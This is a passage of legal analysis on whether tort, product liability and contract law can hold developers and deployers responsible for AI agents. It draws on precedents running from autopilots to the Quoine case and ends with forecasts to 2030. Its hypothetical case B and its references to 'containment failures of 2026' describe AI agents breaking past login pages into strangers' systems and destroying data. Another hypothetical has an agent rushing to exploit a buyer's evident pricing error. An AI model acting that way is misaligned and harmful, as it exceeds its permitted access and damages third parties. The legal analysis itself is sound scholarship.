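Courts have had trouble before with the distinction between ideas and products. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two mushroom hunters relied on an encyclopedia, ate what they had picked and needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court refused to treat the ideas in a book as a product. But it accepted that aeronautical charts could be products, because pilots use them as they would use a compass, and it suggested that faulty software might be a product too. The comparison with a compass is easier to make for an AI agent that runs commands on a computer than for a chatbot that only answers questions, so product law may fit agents better than it fits the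 chatbots in the current lawsuits.

Lawsuits over chatbots will probably be the first to settle whether AI systems are products. In February 2026, Murphy (2026) ordered in *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* that one California court handle a group of claims against OpenAI together. The National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) reports that there are twelve. Despite its title, the order doesn't decide that ChatGPT is a product. OpenAI denies that it is one, and Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* reports that the company made this argument when it asked a Florida federal court to dismiss suits over a mass shooting. Another Florida federal judge had already let product claims over a chatbot go ahead in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*.

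SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* argues that California should extend product liability to the features of social media platforms, citing a March 2026 verdict against Meta and YouTube over addictive design. The jury found negligence, so the verdict supports the extension only indirectly. It does suggest that claimants can win a case about software design without first establishing that software is a product. Legislators could also decide whether software is a product. The EU's new Product Liability Directive expressly covers software, and EPIC's *New Jersey Bill Would Treat AI Chatbots as Products* concerns a state proposal to do the same for chatbots.

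### Proving a defect when behaviour varies

A weak wheel is weak at every inspection, but the agent in case B might break in only once or twice in a thousand encounters with the same login page. The company whose data it destroyed therefore can't prove a defect just by running the agent again.

Herbosch (2025) argues in *Liability for AI Agents* that courts should treat inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect. This would help claimants a great deal, because they wouldn't need to propose a better design. The argument is strongest when the developer meant to exclude certain data and failed, since the model then departs from its intended design. It is weaker when the developer trained the model as planned but the plan was poor, because every copy then has the same flaw, which usually indicates a design defect.

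A design claim would have to compare how often the agent breaks in with and without a safeguard. Suppose experts give the agent the same task 10,000 times and it breaks in on 40 of those runs. They add a rule that a person must approve any attempt to get past a login page, and the number falls to 2. The rule would have prevented about 95 per cent of the break-ins, so it would probably have prevented the one in the lawsuit. If a different safeguard cuts the number only from 40 to 30, the agent would probably have broken in anyway, and the claim would normally fail on causation even though the safeguard was worth having. The developer could also argue that the approval rule makes the agent too slow to be useful.

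These tests require the right version of the model, its settings at the time and the logs, which the developer or deployer usually holds. In California, a claimant could try to rely on consumer expectations instead. According to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), the plaintiffs in *Raine v. OpenAI* allege that ChatGPT failed to perform as safely as an ordinary customer would expect. A judge may decide that the safety of an agent's design is too technical for a jury to assess from everyday experience, even though ordinary people surely don't expect an assistant to hack a stranger.

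It also matters who made the defective part. In *MacPherson*, the wheel's maker wasn't a defendant, and Cardozo left open whether makers of components owed a duty to the eventual user. He held Buick responsible for the finished car and said that buying from a reputable supplier did not excuse it from doing simple tests. A deployer that builds an agent on somebody else's model is in Buick's position, and the model's developer is in the wheel maker's. Under the Restatement (Third), the supplier of a component is liable if the component is defective, or if the supplier substantially helped to integrate it into a product and the integration made the product defective. A developer that sells a complete agent under its own name can't rely on these limits to a component supplier's liability.

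Shrestha proposes a separate test for systems that act on their own judgement. A court would first ask whether the harm came from that judgement or from human design. If it came from the system's judgement, the court would weigh whether the manufacturer or the user had more influence over it. But a developer's decision to let an agent use its own judgement near other people's computers is itself a design choice, so courts can examine it under the existing test and have little reason to invent a new one.

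### Whether unforeseen behaviour breaks the chain of causation

A developer could argue that the agent's decision to break in, rather than the developer's conduct, was the real cause of the damage. The decision would then be a *superseding cause*, an intervening event that relieves an earlier wrongdoer of liability. *The Foreseeability of Human–Artificial Intelligence Interactions* (Kowert, 2017) examines the theory that learning systems are so unpredictable that their behaviour qualifies.

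Courts once applied this doctrine generously. In a 1910 Kentucky case, a railway had carelessly spilled gasoline in a street, and it caught fire. The court said the railway would escape liability if a man had lit the gasoline on purpose, but not if he had carelessly dropped a match while lighting a cigar. Later courts have been less willing to excuse the first wrongdoer, especially when the intervening event is the danger that person should have guarded against. Kowert quotes Judge Posner's example of a zoo that lets a tiger escape and is still liable when the tiger mauls someone.

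An agent that breaks into a computer is much like the tiger, because developers restrict agents to stop them doing such things. After the containment failures of 2026, developers will find it hard to call such behaviour unforeseeable. In the Florida shooting cases, OpenAI says it could not have known what the gunman planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, but in case B there is no criminal user to blame.

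Kowert expects courts to divide fault rather than excuse developers completely. If a jury assigns 20 per cent to the developer, 50 per cent to the deployer and 30 per cent to the user, the developer owes $200,000 of a $1 million loss. In a state that keeps *joint and several liability*, the victim can collect the full $1 million from the developer, which then has to recover the rest from the deployer and the user. The prediction remains sound, though Kowert assumed that software would keep learning from its owner after the sale. Developers now typically fix a model's parameters between updates, so it is harder for them to argue that the customer trained it to misbehave.

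### Deleted data and the economic loss rule

The company in case B may prove a defect and causation and still recover little. The economic loss rule can bar its negligence claim, and section 402A covers only physical harm. Suppose the company spends $200,000 rebuilding its customer records and loses $2 million in sales meanwhile. If the records are property, it can claim the cost of rebuilding them and has a good argument for the lost sales. If they aren't, a court may treat all $2.2 million as economic loss and award nothing.

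American decisions support both sides. In *Thyroff v. Nationwide* (2007), New York's highest court held that a person can sue for the wrongful taking of electronic records just as for paper ones, since it saw no reason for the law to depend on whether someone had printed them. The company can add that deletion changes the physical state of a disk. But in *America Online v. St. Paul Mercury* (2003), a federal appeals court decided that data and software were not "tangible property" under an insurance policy. That case involved claims that AOL's software had damaged customers' computers, which is uncomfortably close to case B.

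Neither decision settles the point, because *Thyroff* concerned an intentional wrong and the AOL ruling depended on the wording of an insurance policy. The argument from *Thyroff* is better on principle, because a company that loses its only customer list suffers the same loss whether the list was on a disk or in a filing cabinet. But the argument helps only with data that the agent destroyed. If the agent copied the records and left the originals intact, the company would find it much harder to show damage to property. In England, the product liability statute doesn't help the company, because it excludes property meant for business use.

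Hyperdimensional attributes software's long freedom from tort claims to this focus on physical harm, the lack of an agreed standard of care for programmers, and contracts in which customers give up their right to sue. These contracts matter less when the person harmed is a stranger who never agreed to them.

### Product liability or agency law

Product liability has a clear advantage over agency law for claims against developers. A developer is rarely the principal of an agent that someone else puts to work, so even a court that treated AI agents as employees would probably hold the deployer or the user liable. Product liability claims concern training, testing and safeguards, which the developer controls, and claimants don't have to show that the agent itself committed a wrong. Evidence that one copy of a model is defective also helps the next claimant. Stan (2026), in *The lawsuits that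 could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*, reports that lawyers are now using their strategy against social media companies to sue AI developers, who have fewer defences.

The case against product liability is that it may add little to ordinary negligence. Where the Restatement's design test applies, a claimant must show that a safer design was reasonable, which takes much the same evidence as proving negligence. A negligence claim avoids the argument over whether a hosted agent is a product. It also covers the developer's decisions about monitoring and updates after release. *MacPherson* was itself a negligence case. If the dangerous choice was to give the agent unrestricted network access, the deployer may have made that choice rather than the developer.

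For bodily injury, as in case C, product liability will probably be the main claim against manufacturers and developers, usually alongside a negligence claim. For destroyed data, negligence looks more promising, though the economic loss rule could bar either claim. There is a slightly better than even chance that, by the end of 2030, a US state or federal appeals court will hold that a chatbot or AI agent can be a product for strict liability. The chance that such a court will hold a developer strictly liable to a stranger who lost only data is perhaps 2 per cent.

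## Historical cases on autopilots, computers and internet bots

Product liability law is mostly about how machines are made, but courts have also had to decide who is responsible when a machine does a job that people used to do, such as flying a plane, issuing an insurance policy or trading currency. These cases are the closest precedents for AI agents because the machine itself took the disputed action, often while nobody was watching.

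### Autopilots

On 18 July 1947, an American army fighter flying over Ohio at 220 miles an hour under "robot control" hit a small plane, killing its pilot, Walter Hyde, and his passenger, Joanne Kyle. The army pilot said he had looked in every direction at fifteen-second intervals, but he never saw Hyde's plane and didn't know he had hit it until he returned to base.

In *Brouse v. United States* (1949), Judge Freed of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Ohio held the government liable for just under $20,000 in a case about a fighter plane flying on autopilot. He wrote that those in charge of a plane under robot control have an "unavoidable" duty to keep a constant lookout. The fighter covered nearly a mile between looks by the pilot, who failed to notice what was in the way. Freed didn't discuss whether the autopilot had worked properly, but it probably had, since it kept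 the plane on course.

Elish and Hwang (2015), in *Praise the Machine! Punish the Human!*, found that the law's focus stayed on human responsibility as automation took over more of the flying. They examined court decisions, federal regulations, accident investigations and press coverage. For the litigation, they drew on Cooling's survey *Considerations in Autopilot Litigation* (1983) and on conversations with its authors. They describe only five autopilot lawsuits at any length and don't count outcomes, so their study doesn't measure how strong the pattern is.

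In *Klein v. United States* (1975), a small plane crashed in the turbulence behind a jet, and the court blamed the small plane's pilot partly for not switching the autopilot on. Autopilot manufacturers usually escaped liability. After a passenger plane flew into a mountain, the claimant argued that the crew had switched the autopilot off by accident because its switch had no guard. In 1962 the court ruled for the manufacturer, Bendix, whose manual had warned that this could happen. A manufacturer lost in *Federal Insurance v. Piper Aircraft*, where the claimant had evidence that the autopilot was on and had malfunctioned.

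Elish and Hwang give several reasons for this. Federal regulations make the pilot in command "directly responsible" for operating the aircraft. A crash usually destroys the evidence of what the autopilot did. Manufacturers fight claims hard, and "pilot error" is a convenient explanation for everyone except the pilot. The certification rules also assume that a human will take over. They require that a pilot be able to recover from an autopilot malfunction even after a delay of three seconds in cruise or one second on approach. If an autopilot meets that standard and the plane still crashes, the obvious conclusion is that the pilot reacted too slowly. A law requiring every AI agent to have a human who can stop it might similarly shift blame to that human.

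The autopilot case most like an AI case is *Nelson v. American Airlines, Inc.* (1968). A plane was levelling off near 27,000 feet when its autopilot pushed the nose down, injuring a passenger, Marion Nelson. The altitude control had given trouble the day before, so the airline had replaced a component, and the flight engineer had tested the system before take-off. No witness could say what the defect was. Elish and Hwang treat the case as one of strict liability, but the California Court of Appeal refused to consider that theory because the Nelsons had not raised it at trial. It reversed the judgment for the airline because the airline had not rebutted the inference of negligence that res ipsa loquitur allows. No one from the ground crew had testified that the repair was done properly.

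A company whose AI agent does something inexplicable could face the same demand. It would have to show that it had set up, tested and maintained the agent carefully, though it might not have to explain the agent's behaviour. The company whose data was destroyed in case B would find this inference harder to use than Nelson did. The airline had exclusive control of its plane and owed its passengers the utmost care, whereas a developer, a deployer and a user share control of an AI agent and may owe a stranger no duty of care. After the containment failures of 2026, a developer could also argue that the inference doesn't apply, because agents sometimes break into computers even when everyone has been careful.

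### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) named what she and Hwang had found. In a moral crumple zone, a human operator who had little control takes the blame for an accident, which protects the technology's reputation. The term comes from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people aboard. Ice had blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, the autopilot disconnected, and the confused pilots let the plane stall. American news reports focused on the pilots, although Airbus already knew that the sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them. Her counterexample is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave massive overdoses in six known accidents in the 1980s. The technicians couldn't see that anything was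 wrong, and the manufacturer got the blame. People seem to blame an operator mainly when it looks as if the operator could have stepped in.

Elish writes about public blame, not legal liability, and the person who gets the blame often isn't the one who pays. In the Ohio collision, the government paid for the pilot's carelessness. Having an employee approve each of an AI agent's purchases makes the company that deploys the agent easier to sue, because a claimant can use respondeat superior to hold the company liable for the employee's carelessness. A company that hopes the employee will be its crumple zone is therefore protected much less than the agent's developer is.

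If a company lets its agent run unsupervised, the claimant has to argue that failing to supervise it was careless. Freed's decision supports that argument because he treated automation as a reason to keep watching. It offers weaker support when an agent takes hundreds of steps a minute, too many for a human to follow.

### Contracts made by machines

Francis Thornton drove into an automatic car park in London, took a ticket from a machine, and was later badly hurt there. The ticket referred to conditions displayed inside, one of which excluded liability for injuries. In *Thornton v Shoe Lane Parking* (1971), the English Court of Appeal held that the company couldn't rely on that condition. Lord Denning reasoned that the owner of such a machine makes an offer by presenting it as ready to take money, and the customer accepts by using it, so the ticket came too late to add new terms.

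In *State Farm v. Bockhorst* (1972), the federal appeals court in Denver held an insurer to a policy that its computer had reinstated by mistake. A driver had let his car insurance lapse, had an accident and then paid his premium, and the computer reinstated the policy from a date before the accident. State Farm blamed the computer, but the court reasoned that a computer only follows its programmers' directions: "If the computer does not think like a man, it is man's fault." That reasoning fits AI agents poorly, but the result didn't depend on it, because State Farm had chosen to issue policies by computer.

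American legislators wrote the principle into statute through the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, a model law that every state except New York has adopted. The act defines an "electronic agent" as a program that acts without review by an individual. Two such programs can form a contract even if no human knew what they were doing. The drafters expected these programs to stay within preset instructions, but they recognized in their official commentary that AI might one day produce programs that act autonomously, and they left courts free to interpret the definition accordingly.

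Congress followed in 2000 with the E-SIGN Act, which bars courts from refusing to enforce a contract merely because an electronic agent helped to make it, as long as the agent's action is "legally attributable" to the person who would be bound. The Act leaves courts to decide when an action is attributable, such as whether a company is bound by a purchase when its electronic purchasing agent exceeds its spending limit.

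### Quoine and the programmer's knowledge

The most detailed judgment on contracts between programs comes from Singapore. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and its own software placed about 98 per cent of the orders that kept the market liquid. In April 2017 its staff changed some passwords and forgot to update that software, which stopped placing new orders to trade Ether for Bitcoin. Six days later hardly any orders were left, so the exchange's system treated two customers who had borrowed Ether as unable to repay and automatically bought Ether for them at the best price available.

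The seller was B2C2, a trading firm whose software normally based its prices on other orders. Maxime Boonen, the director who designed the software, had added a fallback price of 10 Bitcoin per Ether for when there were too few orders. The market price was about 0.04 Bitcoin. In thirteen trades, B2C2 sold about 309 Ether, worth about 12 Bitcoin, for 3,092 Bitcoin. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued because Quoine's terms described filled orders as irreversible.

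In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), the Singapore Court of Appeal ruled for B2C2 on the contract claim by four votes to one. Quoine's main defence was unilateral mistake, which can undo a contract when one party is wrong about a basic term and the other knows it. Chief Justice Menon, writing for the majority, held that the defence failed because the two customers had wrongly assumed that the exchange would work properly, which was not a mistake about a term.

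Menon also considered what B2C2 knew, in case there had been a relevant mistake. No human at either company knew about the trades when they happened. But B2C2's software was deterministic (the same input always produced the same output), so Menon traced its output back to Boonen, who had written the instructions. He asked whether Boonen had known, or should have known, that only a mistaken buyer would accept the fallback price, and whether Boonen had set out to exploit such mistakes. Quoine lost on this point too, because the trial judge had found that Boonen mainly wanted to keep the software running and protect his firm, and hadn't thought in detail about how such a trade might come about.

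The majority also considered what the programmer, or whoever was running the software, learned before the contract was made. A trader who discovers a glitch and leaves the software running to profit from it can't rely on having been innocent when the code was written.

Jonathan Mance, a former deputy president of the UK Supreme Court, dissented. He thought it artificial to judge a trade by what Boonen had foreseen months earlier and ignore the state of the market on the night. "Computers are outworkers, not overlords," he wrote. He would have asked whether any reasonable trader who knew the circumstances would have seen at once that something had gone fundamentally wrong. Boonen himself had seen it, and at 6.15 the next morning he sent Quoine an email headed "Major Quoine database breakdown". Mance would have let Quoine cancel the trades, because this would not have harmed any third party.

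The majority replied that both sides had chosen to trade by algorithm and had not bargained for a right to review the results. This argument is strong between professional traders but weaker for the two customers, because the exchange's own failure triggered their purchases.

### When no programmer wrote the rule

The trial judge expected the law to develop further when a computer could be said to have "a mind of its own". The Solicitors Journal notes that the ruling doesn't directly address software that isn't deterministic. An AI purchasing agent usually isn't deterministic, so the same request may produce a different order tomorrow. Its developer trained the underlying model on a huge amount of data and never wrote a rule about the price of packaging, so tracing an order back through the software doesn't lead to anyone who chose it.

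Part of the majority's test would still work because it covers what the person running the software knew. Suppose a seller's staff notice on Monday that buyers' agents keep misreading a price per box as a price per item, but leave their own agent selling until Friday. A court could hold that knowledge against the seller without identifying a programmer. The rest of the test depends on the programmer's purpose, and there may be no relevant purpose to find, because the developer's engineers had never heard of the sale and the deployer may have told the agent only to get good prices.

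If courts applied the test unchanged, a seller could profit from other people's mistakes by leaving its agent unsupervised. A court might therefore treat what the agent recorded as something the seller knew. If the agent wrote in its log that the buyer had probably misread the price, and it then hurried to close the deal, the seller would look much like a human seller who had done the same. The law already attributes a human agent's knowledge to the principal, but software isn't a legal agent, and its written reasoning may not show why it acted.

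Mance's test is easier to apply to AI agents because it doesn't depend on what anybody was thinking at the time. But the majority rejected a similar test as "wholly artificial" because both sides had been content to abide by what their programs did. An appeal court in England or Singapore may well not have to decide a mistake case about a non-deterministic agent by the end of 2030. If one does, there is perhaps a 60 per cent chance that it will ask what a reasonable person would have realised on seeing the transaction.

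### Case A: the overpriced packaging

The manufacturer in case A wants to escape a three-year contract that its purchasing agent signed at twice the market price. It can't do so merely because no human read the contract. Lord Denning's reasoning and the American statutes both support this conclusion. So does a 2007 English ruling, which the Singapore Court of Appeal relied on, that insurers had to honour policies their software had issued before the insurers knew about them.

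The doctrine of mistake is unlikely to help the manufacturer either. The agent agreed to the price written in the contract, so the manufacturer was wrong about the market, not about a term. Under the Singapore majority's approach, that probably rules out mistake, even if the seller knew it was getting a bargain. The manufacturer would also fail Mance's test, because companies pay twice the market price for many reasons, including urgency and bad negotiating. If the agent had misplaced a decimal point and paid a hundred times the market price, the two tests could lead to different results.

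The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act offers relief for some errors, but only to an individual who makes an error while dealing with someone else's program and gets no chance to correct it. The manufacturer is in the opposite position because its own program made the error. It also had more opportunity to protect itself than Quoine's customers, who were caught by automatic trades in a collapsing market. A three-year supply contract can usually wait until a manager has read it.

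The manufacturer's best argument is that the seller knew, or should have known, that the agent lacked authority to sign such a contract. Without evidence of that, and assuming the manufacturer had presented the agent to suppliers as its buyer, there is about an 85 per cent chance that an American or English court would enforce the contract.

### Bots on other people's computers

In the late 1990s, companies began suing the operators of programs that used their computers without permission. They relied on *trespass to chattels*, an old tort that covers intentional interference with someone's movable property.

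In *CompuServe v. Cyber Promotions* (1997), a federal court in Ohio ordered an advertiser to stop sending bulk email to CompuServe's subscribers. The advertiser had kept sending it after CompuServe told it to stop, and had disguised where the messages came from. The messages used up storage and processing power that CompuServe's customers were paying for, though they didn't physically damage its machines.

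In *eBay v. Bidder's Edge* (2000), a federal court in California went further and granted an injunction against Bidder's Edge, which ran a website that compared auctions. The company's program visited eBay's site about 100,000 times a day. These visits made up less than 2 per cent of eBay's traffic and caused no breakdown, but the court granted the injunction partly because eBay's system might suffer if other companies did the same.

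The California Supreme Court narrowed the tort in *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003). Ken Hamidi, a former Intel employee, had sent six mass emails criticising the company to as many as 35,000 of its staff. The court ruled for him by four votes to three. It held that the claimant must show damage to the computer system or interference with how it works, and that time lost reading unwelcome messages doesn't count. The majority explained the eBay ruling as a response to the threat of interference with eBay's systems.

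The company in case B can easily meet that condition, because an agent that wipes a database has plainly interfered with how the system works. Trespass to chattels also has an advantage over negligence here, because the claim is about the company's computers and doesn't depend on a duty of care. The company can largely avoid the argument about whether deleted data counts as damaged property.

The claim will probably fail on intent. Cyber Promotions and Bidder's Edge deliberately sent their programs to the claimants' computers and continued after the claimants objected, but the user in case B set a routine task and never meant the agent to touch the company's system. A court can also find intent when a defendant was substantially certain that the interference would happen. A developer might know that, over millions of tasks, its agent is almost certain to break into someone's system. However,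 the commentary to the Restatement (Third) of Torts would limit this kind of intent to harm that threatens a particular victim or a small group, because otherwise a firm that builds skyscrapers would be treated as intending the accidental deaths of its workers.

The company would have a much better claim if the agent came back after the company had complained, because the deployer would then be in nearly the same position as Bidder's Edge. For the same reason, the bot cases apply more directly to shopping agents that a website has expressly told to stay away, as in Amazon's dispute with Perplexity. There is about a 2 per cent chance that, by the end of 2030, an American appeal court will hold a deployer liable in trespass to chattels for a first break-in that nobody intended.

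### Online defamation and section 230

The harmful words on early internet services came from users, so courts compared the services to newspapers and bookshops. A newspaper is liable for a defamatory letter it prints, while a bookshop is liable for a defamatory book only if it knew or had reason to know what was in it.

In *Cubby v. CompuServe* (1991), a federal court in New York treated CompuServe like a bookshop. CompuServe carried an outside newsletter without reviewing it before it went online, so it wasn't liable for what the newsletter said about a competitor. In *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* (1995), an anonymous user of a Prodigy bulletin board had accused a brokerage firm of fraud. A New York trial court compared Prodigy to a newspaper and decided that it was a publisher because it controlled content through rules, software that screened for offensive language, and people appointed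 to enforce the rules.

Each comparison was reasonable, but together they gave companies a reason not to moderate anything. Congress objected, and less than nine months after the Prodigy ruling it enacted section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which bars treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. In 1997 a federal appeals court read the section as also ruling out liability under the bookshop comparison, even for services that knew about a defamatory post.

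A forecaster who studied both decisions carefully in the summer of 1995 could still have got the next decade wrong. The courts might have changed course even without Congress. In *Lunney v. Prodigy* (1999), New York's highest court ruled for Prodigy under the common law, comparing its email service to a telephone company. One trial court's analogy was therefore weak evidence of where even New York law would settle.

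The Prodigy ruling also shows that precautions can count against a company. A deployer that monitors its AI agent closely has more control over it, and a claimant may use that control to argue for a duty of care. Section 230 won't help the deployer in case B, because deleting a company's records isn't publishing what somebody else wrote.

### How far these precedents reach

Apart from the defamation cases, courts nearly always attributed a machine's actions to its operator, including in criminal law. Elish and Hwang report that when a New Jersey driver blamed his cruise control for a speeding offence in 1969, the court held that a motorist who relies on an automatic device is still "driving". According to the Solicitors Journal, the parties in *Tyndaris v MMWWVWM* (2020), an English dispute over an AI-run investment strategy, made ordinary contract and misrepresentation arguments. A Canadian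 tribunal similarly applied ordinary law in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a case about an airline's chatbot.

The pattern is a better guide to who will be liable than to what the claimant will have to prove. The operator was responsible in each case, but for different reasons. The army was liable because its pilot was careless, State Farm because it had issued a policy, and Bidder's Edge because it had intentionally sent its program to eBay.

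The machines in these cases were also much simpler than AI agents. An autopilot held an altitude, Boonen's software quoted a price he had typed in, and the eBay program collected auction listings. Each either did what its operator had set it to do or malfunctioned. None was given a goal and left to work out how to reach it, so no court had to decide whether an operator is responsible for a method that nobody chose. The case of the autopilot that injured Marion Nelson comes closest to raising that question, because the autopilot's behaviour was unwanted and unexplained, although it was still a faulty part.

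This difference matters little in contract, because the other party relies on what the operator presented to the world, however the software reached its decision. It matters much more in tort, because an operator who didn't choose the method may not have intended the harm or been able to foresee it. There is perhaps a 1 per cent chance that, by the end of 2030, an American, English or Singaporean appeal court will release a company from a contract solely because its AI agent acted autonomously. There is perhaps a 10 per cent chance that such a court will by then reject a stranger's negligence claim because the agent's method was unforeseeable. This second estimate would be higher if more of these claims were likely to reach an appeal court in time.

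## General models of how tort law absorbs new technology

Courts have treated boilers, cars, aircraft and consumer goods so differently that a lawyer can find a precedent for almost any ruling on AI agents. Two American law professors, Kyle Graham and Donald Gifford, have looked for patterns that hold across technologies. Graham describes how lawsuits over an invention tend to develop, and Gifford tries to explain which liability rule eventually applies.

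### Graham's five themes

Graham (2012), in *Of Frightened Horses and Autonomous Vehicles*, draws his themes from technologies that include cars, aeroplanes, radio and television, and Tasers.

The rules that come out of early lawsuits over an invention can last even when later lawsuits are different. Some early suits over cars were about frightened horses. A 1952 California judgment, excerpted by Alexi, a legal research service, quotes a New York court that in 1900 complained of machines "puffing and snorting through the streets". But in *Indiana Springs Co. v. Brown* (1905), an Indiana court reasoned that a car's strange appearance was no ground for liability if the driver took due care and the car was compatible with the general use and safety of the road. Drivers are still generally liable only for carelessness. Similarly, the law professor Ryan Calo says in Popular Science's *The Secret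 History Of American Robot Law* that lawyers in the 1990s were still invoking an early ruling on a pilot's duty to monitor his autopilot.

Courts also rely on analogies between things that look alike, and these can become less apt over time. A car looked like a carriage with an engine, so the dissenting judge in *MacPherson* wanted to apply the old carriage cases to a Buick's broken wheel. Cardozo answered that precedents "drawn from the days of travel by stage coach" did not fit modern travel.

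Graham's third theme is that an invention's unreasonable risks are hard to separate from its benefits. In 1853 the Tennessee Supreme Court upheld a judgment for a passenger thrown from a train. According to Gifford, the court wanted "the most perfect safety", but it also wanted rules reasonable enough not to deter investment in railways. The court could not simply condemn speed, because speed made trains useful as well as deadly.

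People who adopt a technology early tend to have weaker claims than those who adopt it later. Railway and factory workers are a partial example, although they had less choice than someone who buys a gadget. They were among the first people to work every day beside powerful machines, and courts often held that a worker who knew of a danger and stayed in the job had accepted it.

Finally, there may be few lawsuits for a long time because victims and their lawyers don't know whether they have a case. Gifford cites research by Kenneth Abraham and G. Edward White, who found that injury claims surged only a decade or two after railways and streetcars had come to dominate urban transport. They attribute much of the delay to a rule that barred parties to a lawsuit from testifying, which states began to repeal in 1848. Defective products better illustrate Graham's explanation. In *The Torts History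 Scholarship of Gary Schwartz*, Rabin (2002) points out that nineteenth-century saws and ladders can hardly have been safer than modern ones, yet few claims over them reached state supreme courts. He suspects that small-town lawyers thought a victim needed a contract with the manufacturer, so it never occurred to them to sue.

### Gifford's four factors

Gifford argues that a new technology affects how often and how badly people are injured and how hard it is to prove a claim. These factors, together with the technology's usefulness to society, push the law towards negligence, strict liability, or a no-fault scheme, which pays victims limited compensation regardless of who was careless.

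Three of the factors resemble the negligence test devised by the American judge Learned Hand. Under that test, a defendant is negligent if a precaution would have cost less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. If an agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a $2 million loss this year, the expected loss is $2,000, so a deployer is negligent if it refuses to spend $500 on a safeguard that would prevent the loss. Gifford applies the same variables to a whole economy instead of a single defendant. He takes the difficulty-of-proof factor from Traynor's opinion in the exploding-bottle case.

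| Technology | What decided the matter, according to Gifford | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Railways | Social utility | Negligence, with defences that defeated many injured workers |
| Factories | Many injuries, difficulty of proof, and employers' fear of large jury awards | No-fault workers' compensation with limited payments |
| Cars | Many claims, most of them small compared with the cost of proving fault | No-fault insurance in some states, routine settlement in the others |
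| Consumer products | Difficulty of proof, then social utility | Strict liability, then a partial return to fault |

By the 1890s railway accidents were killing about 6,000 Americans a year and injuring another 40,000. Gifford thinks that the number of injuries, their severity and the difficulty of proof might have led courts to make it easier to recover damages, but that enthusiasm for railways outweighed all three.

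Workers' compensation came later, with forty-three states passing compensation laws between 1911 and 1921. One of employers' main defences had been the fellow-servant rule, which stopped workers from suing an employer over a colleague's carelessness. Many employers expected the rule to collapse and preferred predictable payments to unlimited jury awards.

With cars, the formal rule mattered less than how insurers settled claims. In a 1970 study of insurance adjusters, H. Laurence Ross found that most claimants with provable losses got something, often about three times their medical bills, even when fault was doubtful. More than two dozen states had adopted some form of no-fault insurance by 1976, but none has since, and several have repealed it.

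Gifford concedes that more frequent or more severe injuries can push the law either way, because they leave more victims who need money but also raise costs for businesses that judges consider valuable. Suppose agents break into 10,000 companies' systems a year and cause an average loss of $50,000, or $500 million in all. If one victim in twenty can prove negligence, defendants pay $25 million. Judges who focus on the 9,500 companies that get nothing will want to make it easier for victims to recover, but that could raise defendants' costs as much as twentyfold, and judges who focus on this increase will want to keep the present rule. Gifford accepts that weighing the factors is "inherently a political choice".

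### Applying both models to case B

Graham's themes suggest that the first AI rulings will be a poor guide to case B, in which a break-in destroyed a stranger's customer data. The best-known suits are over chatbots, and in several of them a chatbot user went on to kill someone. A ruling that the killer's decision broke the chain of causation would have little bearing on case B, because no human decided to break in. But a ruling that hosted software is not a product would badly hurt the company that lost the data, even if the judge was considering only conversation.

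An agent's outward form could mislead a court here too. An agent looks like an employee if it writes polite emails and has a job title, or like office software if it is sold by monthly subscription, but neither resemblance helps establish who could have stopped the break-in.

Risk and benefit are especially hard to separate in case B, because customers pay for an agent that gets around obstacles, and the login page was one. A claimant therefore has to identify a narrower fault, such as the lack of a rule requiring human approval at login pages.

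The weakness of early adopters' claims matters more to the user than to the company, which never chose to use the agent. A user who accepted the supplier's terms and knew that agents make mistakes is somewhat like a worker who stayed in a dangerous job.

The easiest forecast to check comes from Graham's theme about a shortage of lawsuits. Businesses that lose data may settle or never learn whose agent was responsible, and their lawyers may see the economic loss rule as a reason not to sue. But lawyers look for claims more quickly than they did in the railway age, and they have already organised groups of suits over chatbots. There is about a one in ten chance that at least five American appeal courts will have ruled on a stranger's claim over a break-in that no human ordered by the end of 2030.

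Gifford's factors are harder to apply:

- **Frequency.** The containment failures of 2026 show that break-ins happen but not how often they happen per million tasks.
- **Severity.** A destroyed database can ruin a small business, but it breaks no bones. But a flaw shared by every copy of a model could harm many companies in the same week.
- **Difficulty of proof.** This is high, for the same reasons that make a defect hard to prove, though good logs would help.
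- **Social utility.** Judges will probably think agents useful, but they may not think an agent needs unrestricted network access to be useful.

Scholars disagree about how much weight tort law gives to innovation. *Torts v. Technology* (2016) rejects the criticism that American tort law discourages innovation. *Torts and Innovation* argues that courts judge defendants by customary practice, which favours firms that copy conventional technology over those that try something new. That would put deployers of AI agents at a disadvantage, because they have few established customs to cite.

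Readers who agree on these facts could still make opposite forecasts. One who compares agents with consumer products, where difficulty of proof led courts to adopt strict liability, might expect the same for developers. Another who compares them with railways might expect courts to protect a useful industry by requiring proof of negligence. The model doesn't weight the factors, so it can't be used to choose between these forecasts. Even the first reader should expect little change by 2030, since California took nineteen years to adopt Traynor's proposal.

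Courts cannot create the third possible outcome, a no-fault scheme. Gifford notes that common-law courts could not adopt a system that limits victims' damages. Legislatures created workers' compensation and no-fault car insurance, and did much to cut back product liability. His model is therefore better suited to forecasting how the law as a whole will develop than how courts will rule. If proving fault costs $100,000 and the typical loss is $50,000, the model points towards a no-fault scheme, but a judge who agreed would still have to choose between negligence and strict liability.

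### Did negligence law subsidise industry?

Gifford's account of the railways depends on a long dispute among historians. Morton Horwitz and Lawrence Friedman argue that American courts moved from strict liability to negligence in the nineteenth century and so spared railways and factories much of the cost of accidents. Horwitz calls this a subsidy and observes that changing technical legal doctrine hides a political choice better than a subsidy from taxes would. Friedman sees broad agreement that railways were good for the country rather than a conspiracy.

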